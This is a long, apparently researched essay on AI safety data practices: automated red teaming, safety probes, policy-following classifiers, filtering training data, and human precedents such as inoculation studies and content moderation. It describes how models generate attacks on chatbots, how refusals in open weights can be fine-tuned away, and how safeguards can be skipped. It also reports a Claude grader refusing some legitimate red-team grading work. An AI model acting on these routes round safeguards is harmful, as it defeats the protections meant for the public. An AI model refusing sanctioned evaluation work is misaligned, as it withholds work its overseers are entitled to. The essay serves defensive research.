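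These rates also apply only to weapons, which few people ask about and experts can describe in rules. Nobody should expect the same rates for manipulation, because a kind boyfriend and a controlling one can send the same message.

The probe detects signs of harm in the internal activity of the model it protects, so the part of the safeguard that takes the least compute depends on what that model has learned. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants the public's model to lack harmful knowledge. Judging by Rathi and Radford's filtered models, a probe on such a model could probably detect the forbidden subject but might have difficulty distinguishing a dangerous question from a textbook one. Cunningham and colleagues did not compare probes on filtered and unfiltered models.

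### Models that write the attacks

Before models could generate red-team data, people wrote it by hand. Xu and colleagues paid workers to goad chatbots into saying something offensive, and collected 5,784 conversations. Anthropic released a set of 38,961 attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Writing attacks by hand is slow and expensive, and a few thousand people will still miss things that millions of users will try.

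In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated red teaming in three steps. One model writes questions, the chatbot under test answers them, and a classifier picks out the offensive answers. The question writer was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the chatbot was the same model with different instructions. The researchers generated questions by having Gopher continue a list headed "List of questions to ask someone". Of half a million questions, 3.7 percent drew an offensive reply, which gave the researchers 18,444 failures to study.

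The classifier rated only 2.3 percent of these questions as offensive, compared with 36 percent of the questions that Xu and colleagues' workers had written. A model can evidently find many of a chatbot's faults without hostile questions or much knowledge of abuse. The classifier supplied the knowledge of what counts as offensive, which it had learned from the workers' conversations.

Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model whenever the chatbot replied offensively. The share of questions that drew offensive replies rose above 40 percent, but 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The model was repeatedly exploiting one weakness, which is of limited help to a developer who wants to find all of them.

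An automated attacker also inherits the classifier's mistakes. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that no human participant got a response with a toxicity score above 0.5, and takes this as evidence that automation works better. But one of its own successes, with a toxicity score of 0.9871, is a polite reply from Llama 2 saying that cats cannot be friends with people because they are not sentient. That reply is wrong but hardly toxic. The human participants may have done worse partly because they were looking for answers that would offend a person.

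Developers have since used helpful-only models for more tasks. Anthropic's system uses them to write attacks and harmful answers, and to set the standard for judging whether an attack succeeded. Sharma and colleagues had a helpful-only model answer each forbidden question, turned its answers into a list of key points, and counted how many of those points an attacker had extracted. Without such a model, they would have needed weapons experts to write the list, or would have struggled to tell useful answers from confident but wrong ones.

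An ordinary assistant doing part of this job may refuse some of the work, as Claude did in Anthropic's public test. Claude graded submissions by comparing them with the output of a model without safeguards, and it refused to grade about 1 percent of them, including 10 percent of those for one question. The refusals had little effect, since rerunning the grader would have changed only 0.26 percent of all results, but developers testing a safeguard still want a grader that doesn't refuse harmful material.

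### Classifiers that follow a written policy

A constitutional classifier learns its rules during training, so changing them means generating new examples and training it again. A newer kind of safety classifier receives the rules along with the text it classifies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that work this way. They reason about whether a post breaks the developer's policy before classifying it. A video game forum could use one to find posts about cheating, which a general list of harms would probably leave out.

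This suits harms that change quickly, such as coded nicknames, because a forum can add each new term to its policy. OpenAI has since published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Among other classifiers, *SingGuard* (2026) comes with a standard list of harms that its operator can narrow, extend or replace, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* lets users supply their own policy.

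Following an unfamiliar policy is still difficult for these models. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model labeled a text correctly under every policy supplied with it only 46.3 percent of the time, compared with 32.5 percent for the general model it was made from. The test is strict, because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong.

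Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained classifiers to judge what AI agents do, such as sending a document or changing a record. Their training data include pairs in which the agent's actions stay the same and only the policy changes, so the classifier cannot succeed by learning that certain actions are always bad. Their 4-billion-parameter model was 89.3 percent accurate on their own test. Qwen3Guard, a classifier of the same size with a fixed list of harms, was 59 percent accurate and missed almost three-quarters of the violations. On another test, AdaGuard scored 71.8 percent, while DynaGuard, an earlier and larger policy-following model, scored 80.1 percent. Some of AdaGuard's lead on the first test therefore probably comes from being tested on the kind of example it was trained on.

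If a classifier can apply a rule it has just received, it may not need thousands of examples of each harm. This suggests that text about harm is more useful than harmful text for teaching a classifier to recognize harm. But these classifiers started as general language models, which had already been trained on a great deal of web text, and OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform one that reasons from a policy. Reasoning also takes a lot of computing, up to 16 percent of OpenAI's total in some launches, and the company often uses small, fast classifiers to select which content to reason about.

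### The knowledge behind an ignorant model

Filtering a corpus also requires a system that can recognize what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues used the general-purpose model Llama 3.3 70B to extract the hazard terms on their word list from 24,453 documents, though an appendix gives the number actually processed as 15,231. The model also rechecked each term individually and labeled about 75,000 web pages to help train the second-stage classifier. A smaller Llama model rewrote papers as lectures, exams and articles so that the classifier would recognize the subject outside scientific journals.

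Maini and colleagues trained their classifier on 10,000 labels from GPT-4o mini. These projects could produce models ignorant of harmful content because they used other models that knew about it.

Anthropic's filtering experiment relied on harm-fluent models more directly. To test their classifiers, Chen and colleagues needed documents that they knew to be harmful, so they had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer questions from the WMDP exam. One of the filters they tried used a "canary model", which they had deliberately fine-tuned on harmful documents about weapons. It flagged a document when the difference

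loss of the ordinary model − loss of the canary model

was large, meaning that the canary found the text much easier to predict. The filter they finally chose was a small constitutional classifier. Written rules and a large model's examples had trained a small model, which then decided what a third model would never read.

This dependence is less of a problem for the case for ignorance than it may seem, because that case is about what people can extract from a model they have access to and doesn't require every system to be ignorant. A developer needs the knowledgeable model only while building the filter, and can limit access to a handful of employees. Labeling doesn't always take a harm-fluent model, either. Llama and GPT-4o mini were ordinary assistants, and picking terms out of a paper takes less knowledge than writing the paper. O'Brien and colleagues' labeler, however, was itself an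 open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, so anyone who wanted the knowledge missing from their 6.9-billion-parameter models could download the labeler instead.

### Theft, removal and explanation

A thief who copied a helpful-only model would have no refusals to remove. This is only a small convenience if the company's public assistant holds the same knowledge, because the thief could steal the assistant instead and fine-tune its refusals away, as OpenAI did with its own gpt-oss. But if the company has filtered weapons science out of the assistant, the helpful-only model may be the only one that still contains it, which makes it much more attractive to steal. An employee with access could also misuse the model without stealing it. A training set full of accurate answers about weapons, written by the model, is dangerous even without the model itself.

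The risk of keeping a harm-fluent model depends on the kind of harm. A stolen model that writes insults well gives the thief little they couldn't find on a web forum, so a developer can keep one for training abuse classifiers without much worry. For weapons science, it would be worth testing whether a model that is willing to answer but lacks the facts could write adequate training examples. A classifier might learn to recognize requests for nerve agents just as well from examples with recipes that don't work. If so, the developer could train the classifier without keeping a dangerous model.

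People who download an open-weight model can leave out its constitutional classifiers and probes, as Xu and colleagues warned about earlier safety classifiers. Someone running the model on their own computer has no reason to install a program that interrupts it, so these safeguards won't stop people who intend to misuse it. The model's developers can still use a classifier to filter the training data before release, and other honest developers can add one to the products they build with the model.

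An open safety classifier is a language model that anyone can download and use as a chatbot. OpenAI advises against this use but tested it. In difficult conversations, the larger of its two classifiers avoided unsafe answers about threatening harassment 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.2 percent for the general model it came from. It also did worse in eight of the ten other categories in that test, though it resisted known jailbreaks about as well as the general model.

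A division of knowledge works worst for people who need an explanation. A constitutional classifier produces a score, which is enough to block an answer about nerve agents but doesn't help a woman who pastes in three months of her boyfriend's messages and needs them explained. Classifiers that follow a policy give reasons, but OpenAI intends those reasons for developers and warns that they can include invented content, even about the policy itself. In the reinforcement learning stage of AdaGuard's training, Feng and colleagues rewarded correct verdicts without checking whether the explanations were true.

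A company could pass a classifier's explanation to the assistant, which could then tell the woman that the messages show signs of coercive control. She would probably ask whether it matters that he apologized last night, or what to do about the location sharing without making him angry. To answer, the assistant itself has to understand coercive control.

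## How people learn about harm and handle dangerous knowledge

People who advise victims of coercive control have to understand it, and most of them learned about it without ever controlling anyone. Both sides in the dispute over training data appeal to human experience of this kind. Wu compared developers to parents who teach a child about racism, and MiguelDev warned of a model as defenseless as a rabbit. The question of whether people need contact with evil to resist it is much older than this dispute, and researchers have tested some kinds of contact in controlled trials.

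### Plato's judge and Milton's reader

In book III of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates compare doctors with judges. Socrates says a doctor benefits from having had many illnesses, because he treats bodies with his mind, and a sick body need not spoil the mind. A judge governs other minds with his own, so growing up among criminals would corrupt the mind he needs for judging. Socrates wants him to know evil from "late and long observation" of other people, not from his own soul.

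Plato admits that this has a drawback. Good people often seem simple when they are young and are easily deceived by the dishonest, because they have no examples of evil in themselves. He therefore proposes appointing older judges.

Plato's account doesn't fully support either side of the modern dispute. The judge has to know a great deal about evil, which counts against ignorance, but he learns it by watching others, which is closer to reading about abuse than to practicing it. Plato also wants the judge to have a settled character before he studies criminals. Sam and colleagues had some success with a similar order, giving models safe text before any lessons about harm, but nobody knows whether a period of safe text gives a model anything like a settled character.

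Defenders of exposure would probably prefer Milton's *Areopagitica*, a 1644 attack on a law requiring a license to print a book. "I cannot praise a fugitive and cloistered virtue," Milton wrote. His ideal Christian considers vice with all its attractions and still abstains. Milton thought books were a fairly safe way to learn about vice.

However, much of Milton's argument is about merit. He wrote that without the freedom to choose that God gave him, Adam would have been "a mere artificial Adam", like a figure in a puppet show. Resisting temptation earns Adam praise. A developer doesn't care whether a model deserves praise, and most would be very satisfied with one that never helped a poisoner, even if it had no choice. Milton's more practical claim, that nobody can tell vice from virtue without knowing something about vice, does apply to AI. So does his complaint that licensing works only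 if the licensers have good judgment, since toxicity filters that delete victims' accounts of harm have the same problem.

### A weak dose of a bad argument

In 1961 the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested an idea close to Milton's. They thought exposure to a weakened form of an argument could help people resist the full version later, just as exposure to a weakened virus helps the body resist the full virus. Their experiment used beliefs that few people had ever had to defend, such as the value of brushing one's teeth often.

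*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands, using the beliefs that antibiotics have been of great benefit and that investing in education is important. One group read essays that raised arguments against each belief and then refuted them. Another read only arguments in favor, and a third read nothing. Two to seven days later, everyone read a strong attack on both beliefs, with no refutation.

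| What students read first | Belief before the attack (1 to 15) | Belief after the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing arguments with refutations | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Nothing | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

Reading only the supporting arguments gave no protection, which resembles the fragile refusals of Maini and colleagues' safe-only model. But the inoculated students started with slightly lower belief scores than those who had read only supporting arguments, so after the attack they were only about half a point ahead of the other groups. On antibiotics alone, their belief did not fall significantly less than that of students who had read nothing.

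The researchers also excluded 188 students whose belief in either statement was below 10. They measured belief after the first essays, so they would have excluded anyone the opposing arguments had already persuaded. The three groups were still about the same size, which suggests the exclusions did not distort the result much.

The students met harmful arguments in two forms. The refuted ones protected them, while the unrefuted attack lowered belief in every group. This is a better precedent for rewriting harmful pages with explanations than for leaving the originals in a corpus. (Inoculation prompting for language models borrows the name but works differently.)

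Most of the recent research on people concerns misinformation. Rather than refute particular claims, researchers teach people the tricks that misleading messages use. In a game called Bad News, players take the role of misinformation producers and practice six common techniques. This is about as close as people come to learning the way a language model does, by producing the harmful text themselves.

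*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 inoculation studies with 42,530 participants in total. Inoculated people rated misinformation 0.36 standard deviations less credible and true information 0.20 standard deviations more credible. They did not become clearly less willing to share misinformation. None of the six outcomes measured whether people became more willing to mislead others, which is the most relevant question for a developer worried that a model will imitate harmful content.

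A person can also catch more false stories just by distrusting everything. Signal detection theory, a method for studying judgments under uncertainty, separates this from real skill. In its simplest form, skill is

d′ = z(share of false stories called false) − z(share of true stories called false)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose someone calls 60 percent of false stories and 40 percent of true ones false, so that d′ is 0.51. If they grow more suspicious and the figures rise to 70 and 50 percent, d′ is 0.52, and they have learned almost nothing. If they reach 70 percent on false stories and stay at 40 percent on true ones, d′ is 0.78.

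Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Inoculation games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious in general. One co-author, Sander van der Linden, helped design the game Bad News. Other researchers have argued that inoculation only makes people believe less of everything. The same dispute applies to AI models, since a filtered or heavily trained model can refuse more harmful requests by refusing more of everything.

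The protection also fades, much as memories do, and repeating the lesson helps, according to *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025). *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a short video shown on Instagram. Among users who answered a poll, about 60 percent of those who had seen the video recognized fearmongering, compared with 38 percent of a control group, and the gap was much the same five months later. However, fewer than 1 percent of users in either group answered the poll, and those who had seen the video were more than twice as likely to answer.

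### Puppets and prison visits

Schools teach children about sexual abuse without showing them any. A typical program explains which parts of the body are private, how to distinguish an acceptable secret from a worrying one, and whom to tell. Teachers use puppets, songs, comics and role-play.

The Cochrane review *School-based programmes for the prevention of child sexual abuse* (2015) covers 24 trials with 5,802 participants. In the 18 trials that tested knowledge with questionnaires, children in the programs scored 0.61 standard deviations higher than children who had not taken part. If scores are normally distributed, the average child in a program would score higher than about 73 percent of the others. The gain was 0.45 standard deviations on stories that asked children to apply what they had learned. Most of the knowledge lasted up to six months, and the programs did not make children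 more anxious.

Whether these school programs prevent abuse is much less clear. The reviewers could combine only two trials, with 102 children in total, to measure protective behavior, though the result was strongly positive. Children who took part also seemed more likely to disclose abuse, but after the reviewers adjusted for children having been taught in groups, the data were compatible with no effect. *Effective Components of School-Based Prevention Programs for Child Abuse* describes a study that asked young women about their childhoods. Those who had not had a program at school had about twice the odds of having experienced sexual abuse. But schools that offered programs may have differed in other ways, and some women may have forgotten the lessons. Walsh, the review's lead author, called in a Cochrane announcement for larger studies that follow children into adulthood.

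Even so, this is good evidence that children can learn to recognize a serious harm from descriptions alone, without their teachers showing them what abusers say to each other.

Scared Straight took the opposite approach. In the 1970s, inmates serving life sentences in New Jersey began giving aggressive talks to teenagers in trouble, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary claimed, without a comparison group, that 16 of 17 teenagers who attended had stayed out of trouble for three months, and more than 30 states copied the program.

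Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *'Scared Straight' and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, reviewed nine trials of prison visits in the United States, with 946 young people, nearly all of them male. In New Jersey, 41 percent of the visitors committed new offenses, compared with 11 percent of those who stayed at home. In a Michigan trial, the figures were 43 and 17 percent. The researchers combined seven trials using the odds ratio,

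[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

where p₁ is the share of visitors who offended and p₀ the share of the others. The result was 1.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.20 to 2.36. If 30 percent of the teenagers would have offended without a visit, this implies that about 42 percent would offend after one.

The trials were small and often poorly reported. In New Jersey, only 8 of the 11 referring agencies assigned teenagers to groups correctly. Without that trial, the odds ratio falls to 1.47, which is still statistically significant. But Van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency*, included less strictly controlled studies, teenagers' self-reports and later follow-ups, and found practically no effect on offending (−0.019 standard deviations, where a negative number means more offending). The visits may therefore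 have been useless rather than harmful, but neither review gives any reason to think they prevented crime.

Nobody knows why the visits might have backfired. One theory is that troubled teenagers influence each other when adults bring them together. The brutality of the talks can't be the whole explanation, because the visit in that Michigan trial was a tour with no talk.

This gives supporters of filtering rather weak evidence against exposure, because the inmates were trying to frighten teenagers who already knew something about crime, not teach them to recognize it. The gap between what the teenagers said and what they did is more instructive. Van der Put and colleagues found that attitudes toward crime improved by 0.46 standard deviations while offending stayed the same. Programs that teach young offenders moral reasoning show a similar pattern. *Effectiveness of Moral Developmental Interventions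 for Youth Engaged in Delinquent Behavior* (Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues, 2023) found an improvement of 0.39 in moral judgment and no significant effect on reoffending. A developer who gives a model moral lessons should therefore test how it behaves, not just whether it gives the right answers about right and wrong.

### Working with dangerous material

Some adults handle harmful material for a living, and their employers and governments seldom rely on good character alone. In England, a social worker who investigates suspected child abuse needs an approved qualification and must register with a regulator that can end their career. Employers check for criminal records, and a more senior colleague regularly discusses cases with the social worker. Trainees learn what grooming looks like mostly from case studies and experienced colleagues. Few of them need to see an abuse image, because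 the police leave viewing those images to a small number of specialists.

Content moderators, who decide which posts a platform should remove, see far more and usually have less protection. Many work for contractors and start after a few weeks of training in the platform's rules. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. It also agreed to mute videos for moderators by default and show them in black and white. In a later case in Kenya, a psychiatrist assessed 144 former Facebook moderators and found severe or extremely severe post-traumatic stress disorder in 81 percent. That finding is hard to dismiss, but all 144 were suing, so it doesn't show how common the disorder is among moderators in general.

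Moderators may also absorb some of what they read. In 2019 the journalist Casey Newton reported in The Verge that several moderators at one American site had come to believe the conspiracy theories they were reviewing. One told colleagues that the earth was flat, and another had begun to doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust. These are only anecdotes, but reading the material to enforce rules against some of it apparently did not protect every moderator from believing it.

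Much of what toxicologists know about poisons is in textbooks that anyone can borrow. It has to be, because a doctor treating a paracetamol overdose needs some of the same facts as someone planning a poisoning. Governments concentrate on controlling the substances. A British laboratory, for example, needs a license to make a nerve agent.

Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens combine most of these measures. In the United States they must register with the government, keep an inventory and allow access only to people who have passed an FBI check. For the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, they must also assess each person's suitability before granting access and continue to assess it afterward.

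Even careful selection of the people who handle dangerous material can fail. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist whom the army had trusted for years to work on anthrax vaccines, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and some scientists still doubt that the evidence was conclusive.

These rules restrict access to pathogens much more than to knowledge about them, since scientists publish most of what they learn. Making exceptions is hard. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended leaving the detailed methods out of two papers on how H5N1 bird flu could spread between ferrets. Officials hoped to give the details to scientists who had a legitimate need for them, but they had no working system for deciding who qualified. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and journals published both papers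 that year. A developer who filters such papers out of a corpus is attempting a kind of control that biologists have rarely managed among themselves.

### Motives, blame and copies

A social worker generally wants to protect children before she opens her first case file. When she reads about a groomer's methods, what she does with that knowledge depends on the aims she already has. A model begins pretraining without such aims, and its dispositions come partly from the text itself. The fact that decent people can read terrible things and stay decent is therefore weak evidence that a base model can.

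The comparison is better for a model already trained as an assistant, particularly if its task is to judge abusive text. A moderator reads a threat to decide whether to remove it and doesn't have to write more threats. Xu and colleagues' chatbot similarly received insults as messages to answer safely. Human precedent therefore gives more support to showing an assistant model harmful text to judge or answer safely than to leaving that text in an unlabeled corpus.

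People can also be held responsible for how they use dangerous knowledge. A toxicologist who helps a poisoner may lose her job and go to prison, and she knows this when somebody asks her an odd question about doses. She can also ask why, notice that the person is nervous and call the police. A model can prompt the user for a reason too, but the user's word is often the only evidence available. Punishing a model would accomplish nothing, so the developer or the company running it has to bear the responsibility.

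Some differences between models and people favor exposing models to harmful content. A developer can test a model on thousands of threats before anyone relies on it and discard it if it behaves badly, but an employer cannot decently treat a moderator that way. A model that recognizes abuse well could also spare people from looking at it. However, people first have to provide the examples. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya, some earning less than $2 an hour, had read and labeled graphic descriptions of abuse to help OpenAI build a toxicity filter. Filtering a corpus can also require this kind of labor.

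Need-to-know rules apply best to AI models when a company keeps the weights private. The company can then give vetted users more access than it gives the public, keep records, and withdraw access from anyone who abuses it. These controls resemble those of a pathogen laboratory, though the Ivins case suggests they are not foolproof.

An open-weight model differs from a toxicologist because anyone who downloads it can copy it, share it and train away its safeguards. The licensed laboratory is therefore the wrong precedent for a developer deciding whether to release weights that contain hazardous knowledge. The bird flu papers are a closer precedent, because nobody could take the methods back once the journals had published them. Unlike a paper, a model can also explain the methods to a reader who would not otherwise have understood them.
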